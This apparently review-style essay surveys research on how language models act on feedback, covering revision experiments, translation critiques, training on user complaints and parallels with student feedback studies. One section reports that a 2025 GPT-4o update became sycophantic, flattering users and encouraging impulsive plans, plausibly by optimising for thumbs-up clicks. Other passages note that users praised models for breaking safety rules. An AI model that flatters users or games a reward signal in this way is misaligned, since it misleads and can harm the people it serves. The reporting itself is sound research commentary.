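In a supplementary test, the researchers trained simple classifiers to tell from a model's internal activity whether the text was too long or too short. The classifiers were right 88 percent of the time for both Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, even though Qwen3 usually changed the text in the wrong way or not at all. This doesn't prove that Qwen3 could use the information about the error when writing, but it suggests that the difficulty lies more in acting on the feedback than in reading it.

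The curves are less useful for predicting what happens over several rounds. Using each model's own curve instead of a single curve for all models lowered the average prediction error from 17.5 to 15.5 words. But for six of the nine models, predicting no change in length was even more accurate. For Llama 3.1 8B, the shared curve was more accurate than the model's own.

### Repeated drafts

In most failed runs, the model repeated an earlier draft character for character. This happened in 85 percent of failed runs on exact-length tasks, 79 percent on lexical tasks and 90 percent on compositional tasks. Roughly half to three-quarters of failed runs ended with the same draft three times in a row, even though the program had rejected it each time.

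Repetition predicted failure later in the run. Among exact-length runs that were still unsuccessful after four revisions, the odds of later success were about 95 percent lower at the highest possible rate of repetition than with no repetition. This estimate adjusts for differences such as the size of the remaining error. It doesn't show that repetition causes failure, since a model may repeat itself because it can't fix the text.

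To test whether the conversation history keeps a model stuck, the researchers deleted the earlier drafts and feedback, leaving only the task, the current draft and the latest report. On the exact-length task, two models produced new drafts far more often. Llama 3.1 8B's final successes rose from 9 to 18 out of 83 and GLM-4 9B's from 4 to 10 out of 120, so most texts still failed. On other tasks, deleting the history sometimes made models repeat themselves more.

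More revisions didn't help much either. Of 144 failed runs extended to as many as 32 revisions, only 12 succeeded, ten of them by Llama 3.1 8B. The solvers in *Feedback Friction* had a similar problem. Making them try new answers helped, but many of those were also wrong.

### What a near-perfect score means

GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 almost always followed complete and correct feedback when the repair was mechanical, so the failures of smaller models on these tasks do not reflect a limit of language models in general.

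These results are poor evidence about the quality of the revised text. A model can reach 50 words by padding, and the program checks only the word count and a few required expressions. The researchers applied stricter checks to two of the weaker models. When an automatic classifier also had to find no increase in contradictions between neighbouring sentences, Llama 3.1 70B's success rate on exact length fell from 88 to 42 percent. The classifier may be too strict, but the drop is large enough to suggest that some texts met the length target but made less sense.

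The scores are also weak evidence of how models respond to criticism of their reasoning. "Delete seven words" specifies the whole repair, whereas a critic who points out that a boundary is slanted leaves the solver to work out the correct shape. Feedback is also seldom complete outside such experiments, since a program may have faults other than the one a reviewer mentions.

### The same judgement in different words

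FELT treats style, valence and granularity as separate dimensions of feedback, but researchers usually change several of them at once. *Feedback as an Interface* (Liu, Tomori and colleagues, 2026) tried to change them one at a time. It used seven open models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. Each model translated sentences and judged the translations of all seven. The sentences came from British and German parliamentary records, and the models translated them between English and German and from both into Spanish and Chinese.

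A judge gave each translation a score from 0 to 100, often with a comment. Another model then rewrote the comment, with instructions to preserve the score, the main issue and the recommendation. The translator revised its translation after reading one of the rewritten versions.

In one example, a German sentence describes heart disease as a more common cause of death than all others combined, but the translation compares it with "any other single factor". The translation also distorts a remark about how many people could prevent the disease. The short feedback contains the score (75), the two errors and a request to revise those phrases. The detailed version adds praise for the opening, quotations from the German and an explanation of why each phrase is wrong.

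The researchers scored the revisions with xCOMET, a model that predicts translation quality from the source sentence and the translation. Its scores appear here on a scale up to 100:

| What the translator read | Average score | Feedback covered |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original translations) | 83.46 | None |
| Judge's original comment | 82.13 | All 294,000 comments |
| Short version | 83.30 | Subset of 29,400 |
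| Detailed version | 80.67 | Same subset |
| Structured, with labelled parts | 83.69 | Same subset |
| Single paragraph | 83.43 | Same subset |
| Neutral tone | 83.50 | Same subset |
| Positive tone | 81.78 | Same subset |
| Negative tone | 81.69 | Same subset |

Short feedback beat detailed feedback by 2.63 points, and it did better for every translator in every language pair. It also scored better on MetricX-24, a second automatic measure, in a sample of 1,008. Whether the feedback came in labelled parts or a single paragraph made hardly any difference. Versions rewritten in a positive or negative tone did about equally badly, but these results are less reliable because the rewrites sometimes changed the severity of the criticism.

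Short feedback did not improve the translations on average, but it avoided most of the damage that detailed feedback did. When translators took a second look without feedback, their scores rose by 0.39 points on a sample of 2,700, so they may often have done better without the judges' feedback.

This weakens the experiment as a test of whether models use correct feedback. The researchers asked the judges only for a score and kept whatever explanation came with it. They checked whether the rewriting preserved the judgement but did not check whether the judgement was right. Short feedback may do better partly because it gives a translator fewer reasons to change a good translation. Liu and colleagues suggest two other explanations. Extra detail may draw attention to too many parts of the sentence, or short comments may resemble the instructions used to train models.

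### Did the rewriting change the message?

Liu and colleagues had two models compare 84 rewritten comments with the originals, and a third model settled their disagreements. The rewrites kept the main issue in 81 cases and the recommendation in 81. Only 70 passed a stricter standard that also covered severity and important details. Negative versions did worst, with 7 of 12 passing. One turned mild criticism of a translation that scored 95 into a much harsher verdict.

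Rewriting the comments also lowered scores in itself. When a model rewrote them almost unchanged, the revised translations scored 1.87 points lower than those based on the original comments. Comparing the rewritten versions with the original comments or the original translations is therefore risky, especially because the averages in the table cover different sets. For example, the gap of 0.16 points between short feedback and the original translations means very little. In a smaller test with three translators, short feedback scored 79.4 after one revision and the original comments scored 81.9, which reverses their order in the table.

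The comparison between short and detailed versions is more reliable, because the same model produced both by rewriting the same comments. When the judges wrote the feedback themselves, short feedback again did better than detailed feedback, by 1.15 points, although the judges may have reached different verdicts under the two sets of instructions.

Length is harder to rule out. Short versions averaged about 45 percent of the original length, while detailed ones stayed close to it. Within each kind, longer comments did no worse than shorter ones, but the researchers did not compare the two kinds at equal length. They also used automatic measures rather than human judges, and did not test the strongest models, which might handle detail better.

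### How much detail helps

Earlier experiments had produced different results on whether more detailed feedback helps. In *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (2024), Stechly and colleagues tested GPT-4 on arithmetic puzzles, graph colouring and planning. A reliable program checked each attempt and returned feedback at different levels of detail. The checker greatly improved results, but simply asking GPT-4 to try again after a failure kept most of the improvement.

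A checker can raise the success rate even if the model ignores the feedback, because each new attempt is another chance to succeed. On the exact-length tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol got 5.2 percent of its first drafts right. If all the tasks were equally hard, nine unrelated attempts would succeed about 38 percent of the time. The model reached 99.6 percent, so it must have used the feedback. Qwen3 14B got 2.3 percent of its first drafts right and would reach about 19 percent by chance, but it reached only 15.6 percent. On this rough estimate, it might have done just as well by starting again each time.

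Nie, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Directional Feedback for LLM-based Optimizers*, distinguish feedback that indicates which way to change an answer from feedback that doesn't. Models did especially well with directional feedback on tasks ranging from finding the maximum of a mathematical function to improving prompts for writing poems. A direction can help by ruling out more wrong answers. If someone guesses 50 when looking for a number from 1 to 100, hearing "wrong" rules out only one number, while hearing "too high" rules out about half. This helps only if the player then guesses lower, and Qwen3 8B moved in the requested direction less than half the time.

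The content of the extra detail explains much of the conflict. In *Feedback Friction*, a full explanation gave the solver information it lacked, drawn from the correct answer, and the gains were large. In the translation experiment, the short version already contained the main issue and the recommendation. The detailed version mostly added reasons and qualifications, which came from judges that could be wrong. These results are compatible with the rule that detail helps when it is correct and narrows down what to do next. Stechly and colleagues' results fit this rule less well, since their checker was reliable. GPT-4 may have been unable to turn an accurate list of errors into a better plan, much as Qwen3 14B gained little from exact word counts.

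It is harder to explain why models kept resisting feedback in the 2025 experiment but revised almost perfectly in the 2026 one, because the two experiments have no models in common. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 are much newer than the solvers that Dongwei Jiang and colleagues tested, but they were also given feedback that was easier to follow. Giving the newer models hints on reasoning problems they still get wrong would help to separate these explanations.

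## Feedback from users in deployment

Users of a chatbot react to far more answers than any company could pay annotators to judge. These reactions are free but can be hard to interpret, and training on them can go wrong. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans, and OpenAI began withdrawing it three days after completing the release.

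### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI published two accounts of the sycophancy in GPT‑4o. The shorter one, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed it to focusing too much on short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) followed later that week with more detail.

OpenAI trains these models with several reward signals at once, including whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. The April update combined changes involving user feedback, ChatGPT's memory of its users and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial when tested separately. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks.

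OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In a hypothetical example, suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.4 on clicks, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If clicks make up 10 percent of the total reward, the honest answer scores higher overall, by 0.76 to 0.63. If they make up 40 percent, the flattering answer scores higher, by 0.72 to 0.64, despite its lower score on the main signal.

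OpenAI's accounts show that the update added the clicks as a reward and that the new model was noticeably more sycophantic, but not that the clicks caused the change. OpenAI wrote only that each change "may have played a part" and that user feedback had probably amplified the shift. It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so in general. Neither account reports retraining the model without the clicks, which would show how much they mattered. The clicks are still a plausible cause, because Sharma and colleagues had already found that crowdworkers' choices tend to favour agreement.

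The update generally scored well on OpenAI's standard test sets, and people seemed to like it in an A/B test, which gives the new model to a small share of users. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but none of the required tests measured sycophancy, and OpenAI released the update because of the positive signals from users. The A/B test relied on clicks, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, so it partly measured what training had just rewarded. A model that had learned to earn thumbs-ups through flattery would be expected to do well on it.

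OpenAI first changed the model's system prompt to reduce the flattery, then restored the previous version. It promised to test for sycophancy before each release, to let behaviour problems block a release even when the metrics look good, and to give more weight to hands-on testing. It also planned to test some models with volunteers before release and to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction when using feedback.

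### Finding feedback in conversations

A thumbs-down doesn't say what was wrong, but the user's next message often does. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024), in *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, looked for such messages in LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of a million conversations with 25 models. One of them read 300 conversations that had gone beyond the first answer. After removing those that were offensive or not in English, the researchers had 223 left, and 77 of these contained feedback. The examples in this table are for the counting program:

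| Reaction | Example | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats or rephrases the request | "I need the numbers from 1 to n" | 37 |
| Asks for clarification | "Is n supposed to be in the list?" | 24 |
| Points out an error and helps to correct it | "No, start at 1" | 18 |
| Points out an error only | "That's wrong" | 13 |
| Praises the answer | "Great, thanks" | 9 |

To search the whole collection, they gave Mixtral, an open model, these five categories and asked it to copy out any matching words. A script discarded quotations that did not appear in the user's messages. Of the passages Mixtral extracted, 43 percent matched the hand labels, and it found 58 percent of the hand-labelled feedback. When the prompt left out the categories and asked only for signs of how satisfied the user was, Mixtral returned 693 passages, none of which matched the hand labels.

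Some of the mistakes are debatable. One user asked a model how it worked, then asked, "Can I make you on my own computer?" Mixtral treated the second question as a request for clarification, while the researchers considered it a new question.

The search produced 173,859 examples, about 15 negative for each positive. The researchers suggest that users correct a model to get a better answer but gain nothing by thanking it.

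Feedback is also common in WildChat, a collection of over a million conversations with ChatGPT. For *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o classify the users' messages. It labelled 26.5 percent as further attempts at the same request that contained feedback, 4.8 percent as repetitions without new information, and 1.25 percent as praise. After the fifth turn, further attempts with feedback made up 83 percent of messages. Many long conversations probably continue because the user hasn't yet got what they wanted.

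Users' praise turned out to be a weak guide to which answers are worth imitating. Don-Yehiya and colleagues (2024) trained a pretrained-only model, Mistral 7B, on about 8,400 answers that users had praised. GPT-4 preferred the trained model's answers to the original's 78 percent of the time. When the researchers trained the original model on randomly chosen answers instead, the figure was 75 percent. Most of the gain therefore came from learning how to answer in a chat, and only about three percentage points came from the praise.

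### Why users' messages are a noisy signal

Liu and colleagues gave several reasons for caution in their 2025 study of user feedback. One was that feedback was hard to extract, even with a better prompt. When GPT-4o-mini labelled every message in a conversation, it found only 36 percent of the feedback, and 61 percent of what it found was right.

Rewarding every praised answer would also teach a model to go along with inappropriate requests. The requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average, and the researchers found users congratulating models for complying with inappropriate ones. In LMSYS-Chat-1M, many of these users were trying to get a model to break its safety rules.

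The researchers therefore concentrated on complaints. For each answer that had drawn a complaint, GPT-4o-mini wrote two replacements, one using the complaint and one using only the original request. A reward model then compared the two. It preferred the replacement that used the complaint 48 percent of the time when it was given the complaint, but only 19 percent of the time when it was given just the original request.

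They also trained two small models on these replacements. Vicuna-7B scored 6.38 on MT-Bench, a benchmark of short questions, when trained on WildChat answers written from the request alone, and 6.86 when trained on answers that used the complaints. On WildBench, which has longer and more complex requests, using the complaints lowered Vicuna-7B's score from 28.0 to 23.4 and Mistral 7B's from 51.7 to 31.8.

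Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench's requests are already explicit, so a model trained to guess at unstated wishes may follow them less closely. This would also explain part of the 19 percent. If someone asks for a summary and later wants it in Spanish, a Spanish summary is a poor answer to the first message, so the reward model's lower score was justified.

### The reply with planted errors

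In September 2026 Don-Yehiya and colleagues argued that the feedback was better than it had looked and that the judges were at fault. They took 500 difficult requests, mostly about programming, mathematics and logic, with good answers from OpenAI's o3. Another model then made four faulty versions of each answer, 2,000 in all. One version swapped cause and effect, one left out an essential detail, one replaced a name or number, and one reversed a logical condition. In one example, a database command meant to delete inactive users lost its last few words and would have deleted every user. People checked 64 of the faulty answers and found 92 percent clearly wrong.

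The model that planted each error also wrote complaints about it at three levels of detail. Gemini 3 Flash and the much smaller Qwen3-8B then revised the answers, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was told the fix, judged whether they had repaired the error:

| Feedback given to the model | Gemini 3 Flash | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3% | 49.2% |
| Only "wrong" | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| The problem | 92.8% | 65.9% |
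| The fix | 95.6% | 80.8% |

The paper's main text gives lower figures for Qwen3-8B, but the gain is more than 30 points either way. The two weaker kinds of feedback were tested on only 400 answers each. Another set of results in the paper suggests that telling a model only that its answer is wrong can do harm. Gemini repaired 79.6 percent of the answers that reversed cause and effect when it got this feedback, compared with 84.8 percent when it got none. A model told only that something is wrong may well change the wrong part.

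The researchers repeated the comparison on 1,000 cases from real conversations, using only complaints that a model classified as applying to anyone with the same question. Feedback raised the repair rate from 70 to 89 percent for Gemini and from 26 to 53 percent for Qwen.

They then asked Gemini 3.1 Pro which of two revisions was better, this time without showing it the complaint. It usually preferred the revision written without feedback. To rule out cases where both revisions had worked, they looked only at those where the informed revision had fixed the problem and the other had not:

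| Cases where only the informed revision worked | Number | Judge preferred the informed revision |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors, Gemini 3 Flash | 205 | 54.6% |
| Planted errors, Qwen3-8B | 574 | 80.8% |
| Real conversations, Gemini 3 Flash | 215 | 34.0% |
| Real conversations, Qwen3-8B | 274 | 54.0% |

When a planted error was the only difference between two answers, the judge preferred the original to the damaged one more than 96 percent of the time for every type of error. After revision, however, the answers differ in many ways, and a version with clearer headings and smoother sentences can win even if it still contains the error. Revisions made without feedback contained relatively more of these style changes.

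The judge also tends to miss errors that a similar model can't repair alone. When Gemini 3 Flash judged Qwen's revisions, it chose the repaired version 87.7 percent of the time if it could have fixed the error itself, but only 72.2 percent of the time if it would have needed feedback. Users' complaints are most useful in these latter cases, so a model judge is likely to undervalue them.

The results from real conversations are much less certain. People and the model agreed well about whether a revision had worked on planted errors, with a kappa of 0.81, but kappa was only 0.24 on real complaints. Kappa can be low despite frequent agreement when nearly all the labels are the same. If a person and the model each labelled 85 percent of revisions successful, they would still agree about 81 percent of the time at a kappa of 0.24. But disagreements matter a great deal here, because the researchers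 used the model's labels to pick the 215 cases in which only the informed revision had worked. If some of those labels were wrong, the judge may have been right to prefer the other revision in those cases. The 54.6 percent for planted errors is therefore better evidence of the judge's failure than the more striking 34 percent for real complaints.

The reply shows that complaints can help a model repair an answer and that model judges may overlook the repair. It doesn't show that Liu and colleagues were wrong about training, because the newer study trained no models. On real data, it also first discarded about half of the complaints as matters of personal preference, while the 2025 study kept them. Both studies could be right if complaints make good training data only after careful filtering.

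### Training on follow-up messages

Jin and colleagues at Meta used complaints to produce preference pairs. Llama 3.1 8B rewrote an answer in response to the user's complaint, and was then trained with DPO to prefer the rewrite to the original. The training prompt also included a short description of the user's tastes, based on their earlier conversations. A model judge preferred Llama's answers to ChatGPT's original ones 32.5 percent of the time before training and 52.0 percent after training on the rewrites. When Llama was trained on new answers it had written without seeing the complaints, the figure was 46.3 percent.

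Nearly all of the improvement depended on filtering. The researchers discarded rewrites that a reward model scored below the original answer, along with other low-quality examples. Without this step, the gain was 2.5 points instead of 23.4. Before training, the researchers also replaced the ChatGPT answers that users had complained about with answers from Llama. This added noise, because some complaints may no longer have matched the answer.

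*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) applies SDPO, the self-distillation method, with the user's next message as the feedback, and needs neither rewrites nor preference pairs. In the paper's example, a user asks for a yes or no answer to "Is water wet?" and the model replies "YES, water is wet." The user objects that they wanted only yes or no. This objection lowers the probability of the extra words, so training discourages them. An unrelated message, such as a request to multiply 27 by 4, barely changes the probabilities, so the model learns almost nothing from it.

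Training Qwen3-8B on about 14,000 WildChat conversations that an earlier project had selected for signs of feedback raised its scores on five tests of chat, instruction-following and knowledge by 0.8 to 2.6 points. Training on randomly chosen conversations instead raised two scores by about a point and slightly lowered the score for hard prompts. These gains are small, but the tests were separate from the training data, so the model had not simply memorised its training problems.

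The same method can adapt a model to one person. After about 50 exchanges with a simulated user who liked short, casual answers, a model judge preferred the adapted Qwen3-4B to the original more than 85 percent of the time. When the user's preferences reversed, the model soon adapted to the new ones. Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that the method would also adapt a model to a user who wanted evasive or unsafe answers, since it doesn't distinguish good intentions from bad ones.

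### Separating faults from tastes

A single message can call for different changes. A user of the counting program might write, "It starts at 0. Could you add a comment to explain it? Also, what's a good name for a cat?" In the first sentence, the user points out a fault that would affect anyone with the same request. Whether to add a comment is a matter of taste, and the question about a cat's name is unrelated to the program.

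*Different Feedback, Different Updates* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2026) splits messages into such parts and treats each type of part differently. A part is a "Fix" if no answer could fully satisfy the original request without the change. It is a "Spec" if an answer could do so without the change, but the change is compatible with the request and makes a valid answer more specific. Anything unrelated, unclear or contradictory is "Null", and the model learns nothing from it.

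The method, called SLIFT, adds two small sets of trainable weights to a frozen model. One set, the Generalist, learns only from Fixes. It minimises, averaged over the tokens of the logged answer,

KL(Generalist ‖ original model shown the Fixes) + λ · KL(Generalist ‖ original model without them)

The first term builds the corrections into the model's normal behaviour, and the second stops it from changing more than necessary. The other set of weights, the Specialist, learns from Specs. It reads a new request and the Generalist's answer, then either keeps the answer or suggests a change, which the Generalist makes.

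When Qwen3-8B sorted feedback from real conversations, it labelled 19 percent of the parts as Fixes, 43 percent as Specs and 38 percent as Null. Training on whole messages would therefore mix each correction with much material that shouldn't change the model's default behaviour. In a separate check, a stronger model found clear and usable feedback for 50 percent of the real tasks, compared with 97 percent of tasks with simulated users. Methods that work with simulated users may therefore do much worse with real users.

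SLIFT raised Ministral 3 14B's score on IFEval, a test of following exact instructions, by 3.8 points to 69.7 percent. The score was 67.6 when Fixes and Specs went through the Generalist together, and 67.3 when each part was judged without the original request. The second result makes sense because "make it shorter" is a correction if the user had asked for one sentence and a preference if they hadn't. The Specialist also needed examples of when to leave an answer unchanged. Without them, the score fell to 57.6, well below the untrained model's. On new requests from the same source as the training data, the full method improved the main measure by only about 1 point.

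The Specialist isn't given the user's identity, however, so it can learn that people who make a certain kind of request often want an example added, but not that a particular user hates examples. Jin and colleagues found that among 5,000 WildChat users, 50 percent seemed to prefer full answers and 36 percent short ones, while 60 percent seemed to want expert detail and 24 percent something a beginner could follow. A default that suits the larger group will regularly annoy a substantial minority. OpenAI made a similar point after the GPT-4o incident and promised a choice of personalities. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time.

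A simpler approach is to filter or rewrite the feedback before using it. Don-Yehiya and colleagues used a model to filter complaints, and a human reviewer agreed with 86 percent of its decisions. *Improve Large Language Model Systems with User Logs* (2026) prompts a model to ignore replies unrelated to the original question and turn the rest into clear instructions for revising the answer. Such a filter can keep a request for a vegan recipe out of general training, but the user who made the request benefits only if the system stores it for them.

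### Users who don't respond

Many conversations end after one answer, including about 6,000 of the 20,000 in the selection that Kleine Buening and colleagues started from and about two-thirds of those in LMSYS-Chat-1M. Some of these users got what they needed and others gave up, but the two cases look the same in the data. Similarly, a user who leaves a draft unedited may have found it perfect or abandoned it.

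Counting only the users who reply can badly misrepresent how satisfied users are overall. Suppose 700 of 1,000 users are satisfied but only 2 percent of them say thanks, while 30 percent of the 300 who are not satisfied complain. The developers will see 14 thanks and 90 complaints, which suggests that about 13 percent of users are satisfied when the true figure is 70 percent. The large surplus of complaints in real conversations is therefore poor evidence that most answers are bad. The number of complaints about each problem is also a poor guide to which problems matter most, since some faults are more likely than others to make people write back.

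Users can't complain about errors they don't notice. Someone who thanks the model for the counting program may discover the missing number only a week later. Beginners are especially likely to miss such mistakes, so the people who most need a correct answer may give the least reliable feedback.

The public datasets leave out other groups too. WildChat gave users free access in exchange for sharing their conversations, which may have deterred people with private or sensitive questions. Many LMSYS-Chat-1M users were there to test models. Both studies by Don-Yehiya and colleagues evaluated feedback only in English, and Jin and colleagues kept only users with enough history and meaningful feedback.

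A few very active users can also dominate a dataset. Jin and colleagues found that a model trained on conversations from 1,268 people did better than one trained on a similar amount of data from only 10. Limiting how much each person contributes would be an easy precaution.

They also tried to learn from requests where the user had not replied to the model's answer. Llama wrote 64 answers to each request, and a reward model chose the best and worst using a description of that user's tastes. This method only works for people who have revealed their preferences elsewhere. The volunteer testing that OpenAI proposed has a similar limitation, because people who sign up to try new models are unlikely to be typical users. Asking a random sample of users, including those who left after one answer, would give developers a better idea of what people think when they don't volunteer or reveal their preferences.

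## Students and language models compared

Borges and colleagues built FELT on the idea that research on students could guide people who write feedback for models. Researchers have now asked many of the same questions about students and models. The findings match fairly well when a model revises an answer in context, but much less well when developers change its weights.

### Explanations and bare verdicts

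*Effects of feedback in a computer-based learning environment on students' learning outcomes* (2015), by Fabienne van der Kleij and colleagues, pooled 40 studies of feedback given by computers. Telling students only whether an answer was right had an average effect of 0.05 standard deviations. The effect was 0.32 for giving them the correct answer and 0.49 for elaborated feedback, such as an explanation. Explanations had the clearest advantage in higher-order learning, where students have to use an idea and not just recall it.

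These averages come from different studies, and the individual effects ranged from −0.78 to 2.29. A direct comparison within one experiment needs a lot of students. For an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference d at the usual 5 percent significance level, each group needs about

n = 2 · (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

The difference in effect size between explanations and correct answers is 0.17, and a study would need about 540 students per group to detect it reliably. The studies that Wisniewski and colleagues pooled averaged about 140 participants. It is therefore not surprising that *Effects of feedback in a computer-based assessment for learning* (van der Kleij, Eggen and colleagues, 2012) found no significant difference between immediate explanations, delayed explanations and delayed verdicts.

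Models that revise in context also do better with explanations. Llama 4 Maverick, for instance, solved far more competition problems when a critic explained its mistakes than when it was told only that its answers were wrong.

Reinforcement learning with a pass-or-fail reward has greatly improved models at programming and mathematics, although verdicts of this kind hardly help students. A pupil who hears that 4/12 is wrong has to work out what to change, whereas GRPO makes successful attempts more probable whether or not the model could explain why they succeeded. It does this over hundreds of thousands of attempts, far more than any pupil would tolerate, and a pupil who made that many might also learn a good deal from verdicts. The figure of 0.05 is therefore a poor guide to the value of a pass-or-fail reward in training.

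Explanations may matter most when the learner is shown a mistake. *A Framework for Learning From Erroneous Examples and Meta-Analysis of Empirical Research* (2025) reports that students learned more from worked examples containing errors when someone explained the errors or prompted the students to explain them. Hübotter and colleagues found that a model with its own failed attempt in the prompt was more likely to fail in the same way again. The prompt also contained error output, so if the two results are related, an error message may not explain the mistake well enough.

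### How much detail helps

*Focus on Formative Feedback* (Shute, 2008) reviewed more than 100 publications and found conflicting results on how detailed feedback should be. Advice on how to improve an answer usually helps more than only being told whether it is right, but many learners ignore comments that are long or complicated. In algebra, Sleeman and colleagues compared feedback based on a diagnosis of each student's errors with teaching the procedure again. Both worked better than no tutoring, but the feedback based on a diagnosis worked no better than reteaching. For the pupil with the fractions, this would mean that explaining common denominators again would help as much as working out where 4/12 came from.

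Cognitive load theory may explain the conflict. People can keep only a few new things in mind at once, so a comment can overload them if they have to work out which parts matter. A comment can also reduce the load by leaving them less to work out. Its length alone doesn't determine which happens. In *Elaborated feedback and learning*, 107 undergraduates received either concise solution steps or just the key formula. When students had to produce their own answers instead of choosing from a list, those who received the steps did better on transfer questions. The steps also lowered extraneous load, the mental effort that contributes nothing to learning.

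Two experiments from 2026 varied feedback that a model had written for students. Mihaylova, Logacheva and colleagues (2026), in *The Effects of Structured LLM-Generated Feedback on Programming Assignment Performance*, used an online course in web development. Whenever a student submitted a faulty program, the student saw the error log from the tests. For some assignments, chosen at random, GPT-4o added one of three kinds of comment. The researchers analysed 3,153 combinations of student and assignment, all solved within 30 minutes. Their statistical models imply the following changes compared with the error log alone:

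| GPT-4o's comment | Time to a correct program | Attempts needed |
|---|---|---|
| One issue, with a fix and a reason | 19% less | 9% fewer |
| Up to three issues, without fixes | 18% less | 18% fewer |
| Up to three issues, each with a fix and a reason | 11% less | 16% fewer |

The most detailed comments saved the least time. They may have overloaded students, but some of the fixes they suggested were also wrong. Comments without fixes did particularly well in the part of the course that covered technology newer than GPT-4o's training data. Twelve of the comments that students marked as poor recommended something from an older version of the technology.

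*Investigating Learner-Aware Design of LLM-Generated Educational Feedback* (Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues, 2026) applied FELT's dimensions to feedback for students. GPT-5 wrote feedback on seven multiple-choice biology questions, which 321 high school students answered as holiday homework. The basic version indicated whether the student's answer was correct and gave an ordinary explanation, without revealing the right answer. Other versions highlighted key terms, listed steps for revising, added more advanced material, covered every step of the reasoning, or included praise and encouragement.

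Students who got a question wrong then tried again, and their second answers were right 64.2 percent of the time with the basic version, the best of the six, and 46.9 percent with the worst. The versions with revision steps, advanced material or praise all did significantly worse than the basic one. More than half of the comments with praise contained no concrete guidance on what to change, so the praise may have done harm mainly by taking the place of information. The researchers also excluded 29 comments that hinted at the answer, 18 of them from the versions with revision steps or full coverage. Excluding them was sensible, but may have removed some of the most useful advice from those two versions. No group received only a verdict, so the experiment can't show how much the basic explanation helped.

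The results for models look similar. In translation, models did better with short feedback than with detailed feedback, and in Chen and colleagues' experiment, critiques that covered more bugs led to fewer successful repairs. But programs with more bugs are also harder to repair, and a model's prompt has plenty of room for a long comment. I suspect many of the cases, for both students and models, have a simpler explanation, which is that a longer comment contains more that can be wrong or prompt an unnecessary change.

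### When feedback comes

A student who gets feedback straight away has less time to memorise a mistake. Kulhavy and Anderson argued in 1972 that delayed feedback is better because the student has by then forgotten the mistake, which no longer competes with the right answer. Shute found support for both positions, with many field studies favouring immediate feedback and many laboratory studies favouring a delay.

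*ManyClasses 1* compared the effects of giving students feedback on assignments immediately or a few days later in 38 college classes. The study included 2,081 students, according to Campus Technology's *Indiana U Researchers Create New Model for Studying Student Learning at Scale* (2021). The estimated effect of timing on later performance was 0.002, with a 95 percent interval from −0.05 to 0.05. None of the 40 class and student characteristics that the researchers had chosen in advance clearly changed the result.

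In the 2015 meta-analysis, effects were smaller when feedback was delayed. The studies it compared differed in many other ways, so the randomised experiment is better evidence, at least for delays of a few days in college, but it is weak evidence about delays of seconds. Corbett and Anderson tested a programming tutor that interrupted students at every error and made them fix it before going on. These students finished the exercises fastest, but did no better on the tests than students who controlled when to correct their errors.

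For a model, delay would have to mean something other than a pause, perhaps how much of an answer the model has written before it gets feedback. Wu and colleagues reduced toxic language further by giving a reward after each sentence than by giving the same total at the end. Delay could also mean how much the model has changed since the attempt. The complaints in WildChat are about answers from old versions of ChatGPT, and a newer model trained on those complaints may no longer make the same mistakes. A student's memory of an essay also fades, but the comments still go to the student who wrote it.

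### What the learner already knows

Help that benefits beginners can be useless or harmful to people who know more, which psychologists call the expertise reversal effect. In *The Effects of Feedback During Exploratory Mathematics Problem Solving*, children with little prior knowledge learned more with feedback, while those with more knowledge learned more without it. These groups may also have differed in motivation or intelligence.

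Fyfe and Rittle-Johnson (2015), in *Feedback Both Helps and Hinders Learning*, therefore varied what the children knew. They chose 108 children who could not solve any problems such as 3 + 4 + 5 = 3 + __. They taught half of them a correct method and gave the others an unrelated addition exercise. All the children then worked on 12 problems. Some heard after each one whether they were right, and the others got no feedback. Feedback helped the children who hadn't learned the method and hindered those who had. In another experiment, all 101 children had learned the method, and giving them the correct answer also hindered them, whether it came after each problem or at the end.

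In a later experiment in Fyfe's dissertation, *Is that correct?*, a computer gave all the feedback with no adult present, and the feedback helped children who knew the method. The information was just as redundant coming from a computer, so the mental effort that redundant feedback uses up can't be the whole explanation for the earlier result. The later result fits Kluger and DeNisi's idea that feedback does harm when it draws attention to the self.

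Experiments with models seem to show the opposite, since stronger models gain more from written feedback. SDPO had little or no advantage over GRPO with small models, and only the largest GPT-3 model was much good at using a critique to remove specific offensive words. The contradiction is partly a matter of terminology. Fyfe and Rittle-Johnson varied what children knew about one kind of problem, and all the children could understand "right" and "wrong". A larger model usually knows more about the task and is also better at understanding comments. A small model that can't use a critique is more like a child who can't understand the teacher's comments than one who knows little about the problem.

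In the web development course, comments on a single issue reduced the number of attempts by about 20 percent for students with at least three years' experience but by only about 4 percent for the others, although Mihaylova and colleagues had expected such comments to suit beginners. Beginners may have had more errors to fix and so needed more submissions to learn about them all. There were only 38 experienced students, and the time saved by each kind of comment did not differ clearly between the two groups.

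### The next attempt and later ones

Feedback during practice can make students seem more skilled than they are. Schmidt and colleagues taught people a simple movement that required precise timing, and gave them their results after every trial or after every 5, 10 or 15 trials. Those who waited longer for their results did worse during practice but better on a later test without feedback. Shute suggests that immediate feedback may lead people to rely on information they won't have later.

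Feedback can also help students remember answers without helping them solve new problems. In an experiment that Shute describes, Phye and Sanders gave students either general advice or the correct answers to verbal analogies. Students given the correct answers did better on a retention test, but not on new problems. The benefit may also shrink with time. In a meta-analysis by Azevedo and Bernard, computer feedback had an average effect size of 0.80 on immediate tests and 0.35 on delayed ones. The two averages come from different studies, so the drop may not be due to forgetting alone.

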